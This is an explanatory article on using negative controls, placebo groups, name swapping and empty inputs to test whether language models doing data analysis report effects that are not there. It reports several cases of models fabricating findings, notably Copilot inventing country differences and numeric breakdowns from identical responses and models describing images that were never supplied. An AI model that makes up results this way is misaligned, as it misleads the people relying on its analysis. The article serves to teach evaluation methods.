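# Negative controls and permutation tests for data analysis by language models

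## How language models analyse text and survey data, and how controls test them

Negative controls and permutation tests check whether an analysis reports effects that its data do not contain. A negative control runs the analysis on material where the analyst knows there is nothing to find, so any finding is false. A permutation test repeats the analysis on data whose labels or values have been randomly shuffled, then compares those results with the real one. Both methods are much older than modern AI, but they have become newly useful because researchers and companies now give interviews, survey answers and whole datasets to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a prompt with plausible words. Such a model can write a fluent paragraph on how men and women differ in a survey even when their answers do not differ.

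### Four kinds of analysis

In annotation, the model gives each text a label or score from a fixed scheme, usually a codebook with definitions and rules for borderline cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one concept from each of 14 political science studies, among them negative campaigning and moral rhetoric. They had 13 models decide whether the concept was present in each of 100 texts per study. Researchers can count these yes-or-no labels or use them in a regression.

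A theme is a pattern of meaning that an analyst reports across several texts. A model that draws themes from interviews starts without a scheme, so it has to propose the categories as well as apply them. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) call this open coding, and call annotation with a fixed guide closed coding. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) used models to analyse 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers. The models attached short codes to segments of each transcript, grouped the codes into themes for each interview, and then built themes across all 15. Expert evaluators rated the codes blind and preferred the models' codes to human ones 61% of the time, but they also found that the models split the data too finely and missed implicit meanings.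 These preferences measure how useful the codes look to experts, not whether the interviews support the final themes or whether every quotation under a theme is genuine.

Many studies go on to describe how groups differ. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation for the concern they expressed about safety, rights and explainability. They compared the scores with the same organisations' questionnaire answers. Business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in their survey answers, while the gap for public authorities was smaller or reversed. Other analysts skip the scoring, paste the answers of two groups into a prompt and ask the model how they differ.

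In the fourth task, an agent does the whole statistical analysis. An agent is a language model that plans steps, writes and runs code, and reports a conclusion. It can take a dataset and a research question, run regressions, interpret the output and try another specification without anyone looking at the steps in between. Brookings' *The train has left the station* describes one job in which an agent produced charts, statistical analyses and a complete replication file in under an hour.

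### How many researchers work this way

Most social scientists who answer surveys about AI have tried it, but far fewer use it for analysis. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had used generative AI in their research and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Among economists, 39% used one that often. These shares are probably too high for the profession at that date, because Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to a coding agent it sells. They may well be too low for today, since the survey went out only about two months after interest in these tools jumped.

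APPAM, a US association of policy researchers, received 322 responses to its *2026 AI Survey* (2026), which ran in April and May. In the past year, 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis, and 80% named accuracy as a barrier to using AI more. A year earlier, *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 433 authors from 50 sociology journals. About 22% of the computational scholars and 14% of the others used generative AI for analysis. Only 4.5% of all respondents agreed that its outputs can be trusted, so a fair number seem to use it without trusting it.

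Flagship journals have been slower to adopt language models. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 2,143 papers published between 2022 and late 2025 and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept. Those papers contained 50 separate tasks, 47 of which were annotation. Thematic analysis with language models appears elsewhere. *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 such studies, most of which drew the themes directly from the data.

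### The usual checks, and how they can all pass

The standard check on annotation is agreement with human coders. Raw agreement flatters the model when one label is rare, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 10% of the texts positive and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of coders. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

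By this standard, recent models do well. In the seven studies where human coders agreed best, Nakamura and colleagues found an average alpha of 0.61 among the humans and 0.47 to 0.64 between humans and models, excluding the oldest model. In the other seven, the averages were 0.28 among the humans and 0.29 to 0.44 between humans and models. Humans and models also had trouble with the same texts, and a clearer codebook for one of the studies raised agreement among the humans from about 0.27 to 0.64. The three human coders were the paper's authors, who had deliberately not trained together, so a practised coding team would set a higher standard. Still, it is hard to argue that a model is worse at coding tasks like these than a careful graduate student.

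Researchers often check less than this in published work. They reported no validation for 8 of the 50 tasks in Desai and colleagues' corpus. For 28 of the other 42, they checked only one aspect of validity, most often agreement with a reference standard. In one case that standard covered 50 of 68,000 posts.

Another common check is to run the model several times and see whether its answers change. This detects only random variation. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina ran their annotation five times and got intraclass correlations above 0.99, meaning that the runs were nearly identical. Yet the scores correlated with the same organisations' survey answers at only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. This does not mean the model misread the documents, since a lobbying document and a questionnaire elicit different things. But anyone who had taken the text scores as a measure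 of private concern would have been wrong, and repeated runs would not have revealed the error, because they do not test whether a label measures what it is meant to measure (the construct).

A model sometimes repeats the same error on every run. In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) used a model to code published articles, with five runs per article, and found mistakes on which all five runs agreed. The model labelled clear cases of classification, such as sorting tweets into preset issue categories, as "information extraction". More runs would not have revealed this mistake, but adding worked examples to the prompt corrected it.

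Polling several models is of limited help because they often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually more accurate. So as models improve, agreement between them may become weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

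All these checks can pass while the finding is false. Suppose two groups have 1,000 comments each, and 20% of the comments in each group are angry. The model labels the first group perfectly, but in the second it mistakes the same 100 blunt but calm comments for angry ones on every run. Its accuracy over the 2,000 comments is 95%, its kappa against the truth is 0.86, and its runs agree completely. Yet it labels 20% of comments as angry in the first group and 30% in the second, and a standard significance test on that difference gives a p-value below one in a million. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that a labeller with 95% accuracy can bias a result by an arbitrary amount if its errors are related to the variables under study.

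### The statistical terms

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, such as that two groups do not differ or that a treatment does nothing. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

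A permutation test calculates a p-value by shuffling the labels on the data. Suppose an analyst interviews five people from the north of a country and five from the south, and all five northerners mention the cost of living while no southerner does. If region is unrelated to mentioning the cost of living, any five of the ten people were equally likely to be labelled "north". There are 252 ways to assign the labels, and only 2 of them separate the groups this cleanly, one in each direction, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The results from all 252 assignments form the null distribution, which is the spread of results the analysis gives when the labels are unrelated to the answers.

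The argument holds only if the ten people are exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels would not change the probability of the data if there were no effect. If a different interviewer had handled the north and kept asking about prices, the people would not be exchangeable, and the small p-value might reflect the interviewer. If a model read the labelled interviews first and chose to count cost of living because that topic separated the groups, a fair test must also repeat the topic selection after every shuffle.

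The false positive rate is the share of cases with no real effect in which the analysis reports one. A correct test at the 0.05 threshold keeps this rate at or below 5%. A language model that answers in prose has no such threshold, so no formula gives its false positive rate. An analyst can estimate the rate by building many placebo datasets, in which the groups or variables have no real relation, running the model on each, and counting how often it reports an effect. If it reports one in 60 of 100 datasets, the estimated false positive rate is 60%.

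A model that never reported anything would pass this test, so power matters too. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect, and it depends heavily on sample size. If 30% of one group and 50% of another hold some opinion, a survey of 20 people from each will reach significance less than a third of the time. To check a language model's ability to detect effects, the analyst can run a positive control, in which the model analyses material containing a planted effect that a working analysis should find.

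Even when a test has the intended false positive rate, many of the reported findings can be false if real effects are rare. Suppose an agent tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, using a test with 50% power and a 5% false positive rate. On average it will report 5 real effects and 4.5 false ones. The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, is then close to one half.

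### A dead salmon and a flu vaccine

In the best-known negative control in recent science, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity tracked the task, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cells, and the software tests each one separately. With 8,000 cells and a threshold of 0.001, noise alone makes eight cells look active on average.

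*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the story as a warning to interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks. The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so the model has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and still found internal signals that correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, just as it would have removed the salmon's apparent brain activity.

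The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. It predicted sentiment with some success from the random network, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains. Such an effect can be well above chance without being evidence of what the network has learned. The paper's remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on a randomised copy, then compare the results. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the reported effects. Choosing the right null is therefore a substantive decision, because the control must lack only the property the claim is about.

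Epidemiologists had already faced the same problem in studies of people. *Negative Controls*, a 2010 paper in *Epidemiology* by Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen, set out the general method. The term comes from the laboratory, where a biologist repeats an experiment without the active ingredient. Researchers who only observe patients cannot do this, but they can look at an outcome that the treatment could not affect, or at an exposure that could not cause the outcome. One of the paper's examples is the flu vaccine in older people. Vaccinated people died less often in winter, which looked like a strong effect of the vaccine. But they also died less often before the flu season began and had fewer hospital stays for injuries, and the vaccine could not explain either difference. More likely, healthier people were more inclined to get vaccinated, which inflated the vaccine's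 apparent benefit.

Such a control is informative only if it is subject to the same biases as the real comparison. Injuries work as a control because frailty raises the risk of both falling and dying in winter. Later epidemiologists used many negative controls at once to calibrate their p-values.

### Where false findings come from

Suppose a bank asks a model to compare older and younger customers' comments on its app, and the model reports that older customers find the app more confusing. If that is false, the error has four possible sources.

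A finding can come from the model's prior expectation, which is what it would say about a group or topic from its training and the prompt without reading the data. For example, "Older people struggle with apps" is a safe guess that a model can produce from an empty file. A finding can also come from sampling chance, the ordinary statistical risk that a batch of comments happens to include a few more confused older customers, even though older customers are no more likely to be confused across the bank's customers as a whole.

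Repeated searching increases that risk. If an analyst or agent tests twenty independent topics at the 0.05 threshold and none has a real effect, the probability of at least one significant result is 64%. If the report mentions only the significant topic, readers can't tell that nineteen others were tested.

Finally, a labelling error occurs when the model's labels do not match the construct. For example, the model may label short, abrupt sentences as confused, and older customers may write more of them. The labels would then differ by age, and would do so again in a new sample, even though older customers are no more confused. Shuffling customers' ages after the labelling will not expose this error, because the labels really do differ by age. To find it, someone has to read a sample of comments from both age groups and check the labels. One source of error can also contribute to another.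 If the model sees each customer's age while it labels, its prior expectation can influence the labels.

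## Placebo groups made from identical or randomly labelled responses

A comparison between groups is easy to turn into a negative control, because the analyst can keep the responses and change only the group names. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one set of responses, preferably from the study itself.
2. Attach group names that carry no information. Either copy the whole set once for each group, or keep each response once and draw its group at random.
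3. Shuffle the rows and give the file to the model, with the prompt and settings planned for the real analysis.
4. Count the differences the model reports, using a rule written down beforehand for what counts as one.

### Kucharski's tests of Copilot

In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?* (2026), the mathematician Adam Kucharski tested Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that many companies use for quick data analysis. He created 2,000 free-text responses about emotions and labelled them "UK", then copied them under the label "US". He shuffled all 4,000 rows and asked Copilot how the US and UK responses differed. Copilot answered that the two countries expressed similar emotional states but differed in tone, intensity and wording style, and described these differences in detail. The differences could not be real, because the two sets of responses were identical.

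For the second test, Kucharski had a language model write 200 statements about career aspirations, then copied the same statements under five labels: US, UK, France, Germany and Italy. Copilot again described how the countries differed. When he asked it to dig deeper, it ran a keyword count that gave identical results for every country, because the statements were the same. Despite this result, Copilot then offered a more detailed breakdown in which Italians were three times more likely than Britons to want a career in the arts, and Americans were 1.5 times more business-focused than the French. This is arguably worse than the first answer, because a careful user who asked for numbers as a check would have received invented ones, even though the correct count was already in the conversation.

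Kucharski used the default Copilot that comes with a Microsoft 365 Business account, not the separate version built into Microsoft's office programs. He left it in "auto" mode, in which the software picks the model. He cites a report that about 97% of Copilot use involves this default version. He also warns that once people know about the failure, it seems obvious that another model or prompt would have avoided it, so he recommends writing down a prediction before trying one.

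### What happened when others repeated the tests

The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* repeated the career test with several products. In *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, Frailey (2026) reran both of Kucharski's files with the country names replaced by numbers, then added a file with random labels.

| Test | File | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
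| Kucharski | Emotions and careers, copies, real country names | Copilot, auto | Invented differences in both |
| The Decoder | Careers, copies, real country names | Copilot, auto; Gemini Flash 3.5 | Invented differences |
| The Decoder | Same | ChatGPT Instant; Claude Opus 4.7; Copilot and Gemini in thinking modes | Found the copies |
| Frailey | Emotions and careers, copies, numbered countries | Copilot, "smart" | Invented differences in both |
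| Frailey | Emotions, copies, numbered countries | Copilot, "think deeper" | Invented differences |
| Frailey | Emotions and careers, copies, numbered countries | Claude Opus 4.6 | Found the copies in both |
| Frailey | 1,000 different responses, random country numbers | Claude | "Real but moderate" differences |

The two follow-ups disagree about whether Copilot does better when it thinks for longer. They used different files and labels, so it is hard to say why. Whether the model runs code seems to matter more. ChatGPT and Claude wrote short Python programs to count the statements, and the counts matched exactly. Even this was not fully reliable. Kucharski mentions other people's experiments in which Claude reportedly recognised the data as fake but miscounted the statements on one run, and made things up on another when the prompt cast it as a statistics expert.

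Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the emotions file, Claude found only 400 different statements among the 4,000 rows, each equally common in both countries, and suggested that someone might be using the file as a test. Counting duplicates would not help with real survey answers, which rarely repeat word for word. A model that passes has shown only that it can find copies, and may still be unable to tell whether two groups of people differ.

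### Exact copies and random labels

Frailey's last file did not have that giveaway. Claude wrote 1,000 different responses, and Frailey assigned each one to a numbered country at random. Claude then analysed the file and produced charts and a short write-up of "real but moderate" differences between five countries in opening verbs, degree of certainty, sentence framing and themes.

When the groups are exact copies, they contain the same answers in the same numbers, so sampling chance cannot explain a reported difference. The model must have invented it or made a mistake in reading or counting. Exact copies can also test annotation, since identical texts should get identical labels. Any mismatch is either random inconsistency or an effect of the group name, if the model can see it. Kucharski warns that labelling one response at a time makes such inconsistency more likely, because the model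 cannot see the whole dataset to help it apply the same standard throughout.

Randomly labelled groups still differ slightly. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 responses mention money, and each of the five countries gets 200 responses. On average, the highest and lowest countries will differ by between six and seven percentage points. A typical file might have one country at 17% and another at 23%. A model that reports those percentages describes the file correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that people in one country care more about money, because another random draw would probably put a different country on top.

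"Real but moderate" is therefore true of the 1,000 responses but false of the countries, and most readers would take it as a claim about the countries. An analyst who uses random labels needs a scoring rule that separates claims about the responses from claims about the countries. A reasonable rule would count a false finding when the model presents a difference as a feature of the groups, but not when it reports the difference and adds that chance could explain it.

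Chance differences can be large in real text. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) describes an experiment that randomly divided transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates into two collections and looked for words more typical of one than the other. The collections did not differ systematically, yet for most random divisions a standard test flagged far more than the expected 5% of words at the 0.05 threshold. The test treats every occurrence of a word as independent, but debates have topics, so a word may appear dozens of times in one transcript and never in the next. Survey answers can cluster in the same way, so if one person has answered several questions, all of that person's answers should get the same random label. Otherwise the placebo groups will be more alike than real groups of unrelated people.

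Models also report false differences between collections that are not placebos. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) gave GPT-3 samples from two text collections and had it propose 60 ways in which they differed. When the proposals were checked against the texts, many named a property that was no more common in the collection it was supposed to describe than in the other. The paper treated the proposals as hypotheses and discarded those that failed a significance test. GPT-3 is now very old, but this is still a sensible way to treat a model's list of differences.

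### Hiding the group names

A false difference in a placebo file doesn't show why the model reported it. Kucharski suspected stereotypes, and a finding that Italians are artistic fits that explanation. An analyst can check this by replacing the group names with "Group A" and "Group B" and running the analysis again. If the finding disappears, it probably depended on the names.

In Frailey's rerun, Copilot still reported differences, describing Country 1 as expressing emotion in a vivid, metaphorical way and Country 2 as more direct and absolute. In the career file, it even gave the numbered countries the flags of Canada, Brazil, Japan, Germany and South Africa. Stereotypes about Britons and Americans therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the prior expectation may come from the prompt, since asking how groups differ implies that they do. Frailey's prompt was slightly more neutral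 than Kucharski's, asking whether Copilot could look for differences, but this did not visibly change the outcome.

Hiding names takes more care on real data. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) sets out a protocol for tables of named items such as genes or companies. The analyst replaces each name with the same code throughout and checks whether other columns could reveal the item's identity. The model then analyses the coded and named versions in separate sessions, and the analyst compares the answers. In one test, Claude ranked candidate genes as targets for cancer drugs. It put KRAS first when it saw the name and fifth when it saw a code. It justified the higher rank by saying that drugs against KRAS already exist, which is true but was not in the table.

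Across four cancers, hiding the names changed 16% of the top-20 lists on average. Cuccarese ran each cancer comparison only once, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of that. Comparing two runs with the names visible would have measured this variation. In a similar test on 500 large US companies, hiding the stock symbols changed about 7 of the top 20, with little variation over five runs. Among the cancers, the names mattered most where the data were ambiguous. The lists overlapped by 90% for a leukaemia with clear genetic signals and by 75% for a brain cancer with weak ones. If that pattern holds for text, analyses of open-ended survey answers would be especially prone to this effect, because differences between groups of respondents are usually weak.

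Hiding also fails when the content identifies the group. A respondent who writes "colour" and complains about the NHS is British under any label.

### Swapping the group names

Swapping keeps the names visible but attaches them to the wrong responses, so the British answers are labelled "US" and the American answers "UK". A finding that comes from the responses moves with them to the other name, so one that stays with its original name came from the model.

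Often both the responses and the country names contribute to the reported US−UK difference, and simple arithmetic can separate them. Let *r* be the part that comes from the responses and *n* the part that comes from the names. With the correct labels, the measured difference is *r* + *n*. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of *r*, so the difference becomes *n* − *r*. Half the sum of the two results is *n*, and half their difference is *r*. Suppose the model scores answers labelled US as 12 points more enthusiastic with the correct labels and 8 points more enthusiastic after the swap. The names then account for 10 points and the responses for 2. This assumes that the two parts add up, and each figure should be an average over several runs.

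Swapping reveals nothing about exact copies, because the swapped file is the same file with its rows in a different order.

There seems to be no published test that hides or swaps group names on real open-ended survey answers and then asks a model how the groups differ. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of text. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), four models labelled 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral, once without a party name and once under each of four party names. The Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the far-right Freedom Party's name raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. Human coders in the original experiment reacted only to these two parties' names, whereas the models also reacted to the names of the two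 centrist parties.

Using the party name isn't always a mistake, since "a modern immigration policy" may well mean different things from different parties. But an analyst who then uses the model's labels to show that the parties differ is partly measuring the model's prior associations with them.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) changed only the gender in 617 real care records from London and had models summarise both versions. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences, but those from Google's Gemma focused more on health problems when the record described a man. Rickman also ran the swapped records through the tools meant to score the summaries, and dropped one that gave different sentiment scores to texts that were identical except for gender. Without this check, Rickman could have attributed that tool's bias to the summarising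 models.

The closest test for interviews hides the interviewee's identity but does not swap it. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had three small open models summarise 154 life-story interviews and list each person's core values, with and without a sentence giving the interviewee's race and gender. With one model, the added sentence made "hard work" more common for white men and less common for white women. With the sentence added, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. Many of the shifts were small, and with 20 values and four groups per model, chance could account for a few. The result for Black men is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared in all three models.

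These models are all small or old, and newer ones vary. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports on multiple-choice questions about rich and poor people in which the options kept their text but got new labels. With group words as labels, four models kept choosing the same text in 92% to 100% of cases. The choices of another model, Laya, shifted by 13 percentage points.

### What a handful of demonstrations can establish

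Kucharski's tests are single demonstrations on made-up data, run on default settings that an expert would have changed. For some purposes, these limitations don't matter. A reported difference between exact copies can only be an error, so one failure is enough to show that this product can produce a detailed, confident comparison with no basis in the data. Most people also use the default settings.

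But the demonstrations don't show how often this happens. Copilot's automatic modes invented differences in all five published runs on copied files: two by Kucharski, two by Frailey and one by The Decoder. These were not five independent trials of one fixed system, because all five used the same two sets of responses and the automatic mode may have picked different models. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate would run from 48% to 100%. People are also more likely to publish a striking failure than an uneventful success. Estimating a usable rate would require many placebo files made from real responses, and the estimate would apply only to the model and prompt tested. All the models in these tests now have stronger successors.

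## Empty, irrelevant and patternless inputs

Unlike a placebo group, a null input removes the relevant content altogether. The analyst sends the usual prompt with an empty file, an unrelated text or a patternless series of numbers, so any finding the model reports must come from the prompt and the model's training. This is the most direct way to see a model's prior, but it shows only what the model produces when the input contains no relevant data that could override that prior.

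### Themes without transcripts

Suppose a researcher has interviewed 20 nurses about night shifts, and a model reports eight themes in the transcripts, including fatigue, strained family life and support from colleagues. Most people could have guessed those three. To find out how many of the eight the model could have guessed, the researcher gives it the research question, the interview questions and a description of the participants, but no transcripts, and asks for eight themes in the same format.

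Someone who doesn't know which list is which then matches the themes, using a rule written down beforehand. The rule should require the same claim, not just the same topic. "Night shifts strain marriages" and "family helps nurses cope" are both about family but don't match. The overlap is the share of the reported themes that also appear in the no-data list.

The overlap between a no-data run and a real run should be compared with the overlap between two real runs, because themes vary from run to run even with the same transcripts. If two real runs share seven of eight themes on average, and a no-data run shares six with a real run, the transcripts have changed the list very little. If the no-data run shares only two, most of the list depends on the transcripts. Each comparison should use single lists of equal length, since ten pooled no-data lists would cover almost every plausible theme.

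High overlap is ambiguous because a good guess, such as that night shifts make people tired, can also be true. The interview questions also shape both lists. Childs, in *Transcript-to-Text Thematic Analysis*, points out that asking people about risks and benefits may naturally produce a theme about trade-offs. When overlap is high, the model's list is therefore weak evidence of what the nurses said, and someone still has to check the transcripts. Low overlap doesn't prove that the themes came from the transcripts, because a model can also invent an unusual theme.

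No published study seems to run exactly this baseline on interviews. Liu, Yu and He (2024) ran a similar test in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*. They asked GPT-4o what distinguishes two groups of items, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews, and gave it either 30 labelled examples or none. They then used each proposed rule to classify new items. Across five datasets, the best rule averaged 68.6% accuracy whether or not GPT-4o had seen examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Human evaluators slightly preferred the rules written without examples.

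Equal accuracy does not prove that the rules were the same. A stronger test in the same paper swapped the labels on the examples, so fake reviews were labeled genuine and genuine ones fake. A model that relied on the examples would have proposed roughly the opposite rules and scored well below 50%. Instead, average accuracy fell only to 65.2%, and the drop was even smaller with a different prompt layout.

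In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues showed the model six supposedly positive texts, of which up to five were negative, and asked for a pattern and the examples that supported it. The model kept citing the positive texts, even when there was only one. Asking the model for supporting quotes is therefore an unreliable way to check a theme, because the quotes can be real while most of the data contradict the theme. The models in this study are now old, and general knowledge was unusually useful for its tasks.

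A more decisive control uses transcripts that cannot support the expected themes. Childs paired the background description from one study with interviews from another. One study was about location-sharing apps, and the other was about the technology that college athletes use. The themes matched the background description instead of the interviews, and it took some investigation to identify the prompt as the cause. Childs also encountered the problem by accident, when a prompt with a leftover reference to college athletics produced codes about student athletes from interviews that never mentioned them. Childs used an older open model, Llama 3 70B, and does not report how many themes were wrong. But the control is easy to repeat, and its result is much clearer than overlap because a theme about student athletes cannot come from interviews about location sharing.

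### Images that nobody supplied

Models also describe material that is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, such as what fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. More than 60% of the time, on average, the models described visual details without mentioning that the image was missing. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd photograph that did not exist. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models, so telling a model to stick to the data does not prevent this error when the data are missing.

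The researchers also removed the images from six standard benchmarks, and four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This is partly due to chance. On one microscopy benchmark with up to five answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 44% without them, while random guessing would give about 20%. The rest of the 44% presumably came from general knowledge and clues in the questions. Such clues can be very informative. A small text-only model trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark beat radiologists by more than 10%.

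The wording of the prompt can affect the result of a no-data baseline. On a benchmark covering 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was simply left out. Leaving it out gave higher accuracy in 23 subjects and lower accuracy in 5. If the same holds for text, asking a model which themes it would expect may underestimate what it would report if the transcripts failed to load. A researcher can run both versions, and leaving the file out without comment also tests for a practical fault, such as a failed upload in an automated pipeline.

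### "N/A" as an input to a classifier

Researchers used null inputs to correct language models before chatbots became common. In 2021, a typical way to classify texts with GPT-3 was to write a prompt with a few labelled examples, add the new text, and read off the probability of each label as the next word. Some labels got high probabilities whatever the text was. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed measuring this bias by putting "N/A" or a similar placeholder where the text would go. If p(y | x) is the model's probability of label y for text x, and p̂(y) is its average probability for the placeholders, the corrected probability is

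q(y) = [p(y | x) / p̂(y)] / Σₖ [p(k | x) / p̂(k)]

where the sum runs over all the labels. The correction makes every label equally likely for a text with no content.

Suppose a model gives "N/A" a 70% probability of being positive and 30% of being negative, and gives a real review 60% and 40%. Without correction, the review is labeled positive. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for positive and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for negative, or 39% and 61% after rescaling. The corrected label is negative because the model gave the review a lower probability of being positive than it gave the empty input.

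Later work found that a placeholder is not always neutral. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (2023), a model had to decide whether a sentence answered a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards "yes", apparently because the two strings match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei et al., 2023) instead used random words from the dataset and averaged over many draws, which also captures bias from the subject's vocabulary. But *Batch Calibration* reports that random words can fail too, perhaps because the model finds accidental connections between them and the examples. *Beyond Performance* (2024) found that one measure of label bias was substantially worse in Llama 2 models after they were trained to follow instructions.

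Many current models return only text, not label probabilities, so analysts can rarely apply the formula directly. They can still send a few dozen contentless answers, such as "n/a", "nothing" or a single dash, through the annotation prompt and count the labels. Real surveys contain many such answers. Suppose a model labels 15% of them "dissatisfied". If 10% of younger customers and 40% of older customers leave such answers, this error alone adds 1.5 percentage points to the younger group's dissatisfaction rate and 6 points to the older group's.

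### Number series without a rule

An input can also contain plenty of data but no pattern. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) showed five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series of whole numbers and asked them to explain the regularity in one sentence. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The title comes from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding eight each time, and others followed such a rule except for one number, which was off by one. Another 100 series consisted of random numbers from 1 to 99, and 100 more were random but increasing.

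All five models correctly explained every series that had a constant step. For the random series, they mostly answered with a rule. A second version of the prompt included the option to answer that the series was random.

| Model | Gave a rule for a random series | Same, "random" allowed | Gave a rule that contradicted the numbers | Same, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 17% | 92% | 17% |
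| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% | 100% | 14% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 72% | 13% | 48% | 6% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 86% | 7% | 57% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 83% | 70% | 69% | 70% |

The study counts only contradictory rules as errors, but when it is used as a negative control, every rule is a false finding. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 noted that the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time while the other two rise by 24. This rule fits all five numbers but would fail on the sixth. Many other rules did not fit even the numbers given. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits and then alternately adding and subtracting 29, which works once and then fails.

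The researchers used o3 to judge all the answers, after a trial in which it agreed with them in 20 of 21 cases about whether an explanation was acceptable. It rejected 48 of its own 100 answers on the random series. So a second pass that checked each reported pattern against the data would have caught many of the contradictory rules, though not the ones that fit by chance.

Adding a sentence to the prompt that allowed "random" as an answer made a large difference for four of the five models. The original prompt asked for "the regularity", which implies that there is one. With the added sentence, models still explained every series with a constant step, the simplest kind of pattern. But o4-mini called 59% of one kind of nearly regular series random, although a clear rule fitted all but one number. The study counts that answer as acceptable, but an analyst looking for weak effects might not,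 and would need a positive control to measure how much the added sentence reduces statistical power.

The nearly regular series may be a better guide to real data than the random ones, because real data usually contain some structure. Even when allowed to answer "random", the models averaged 78% success on random series but only 45% to 54% on nearly regular ones. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 stated that each number is eight more than the last, although the final step is seven.

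### Plots that contradict expectations

An analyst can test whether a model's answer comes from the data or from its expectations by giving it data that contradict those expectations. bluffbench, a test from the data-science software company Posit, does this with plots. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly altered well-known datasets. In one about cars, they reversed the horsepower values, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. They asked three models to plot the data and describe the result. All three described more powerful cars as using more fuel, which is the usual relationship but the opposite of what the plot showed.

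In the initial results, the models correctly described fewer than 10% of the altered famous datasets. They correctly described 50% to 65% of the invented datasets with suggestive names, such as one in which exam scores jump for students who study 20 to 25 hours a week but show no other trend. With neutral names such as "x" and "y", they reached 67% to 85%.

A follow-up, *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026), reported scores of 85% to 100% on neutral plots, which suggests that poor vision was not the main problem. The neutral plots showed different data, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. But a separate copy of the model, told to ignore the axis labels, also described the altered plots fairly accurately. When the main model received that description, it usually questioned or ignored it and still reported the expected trend.

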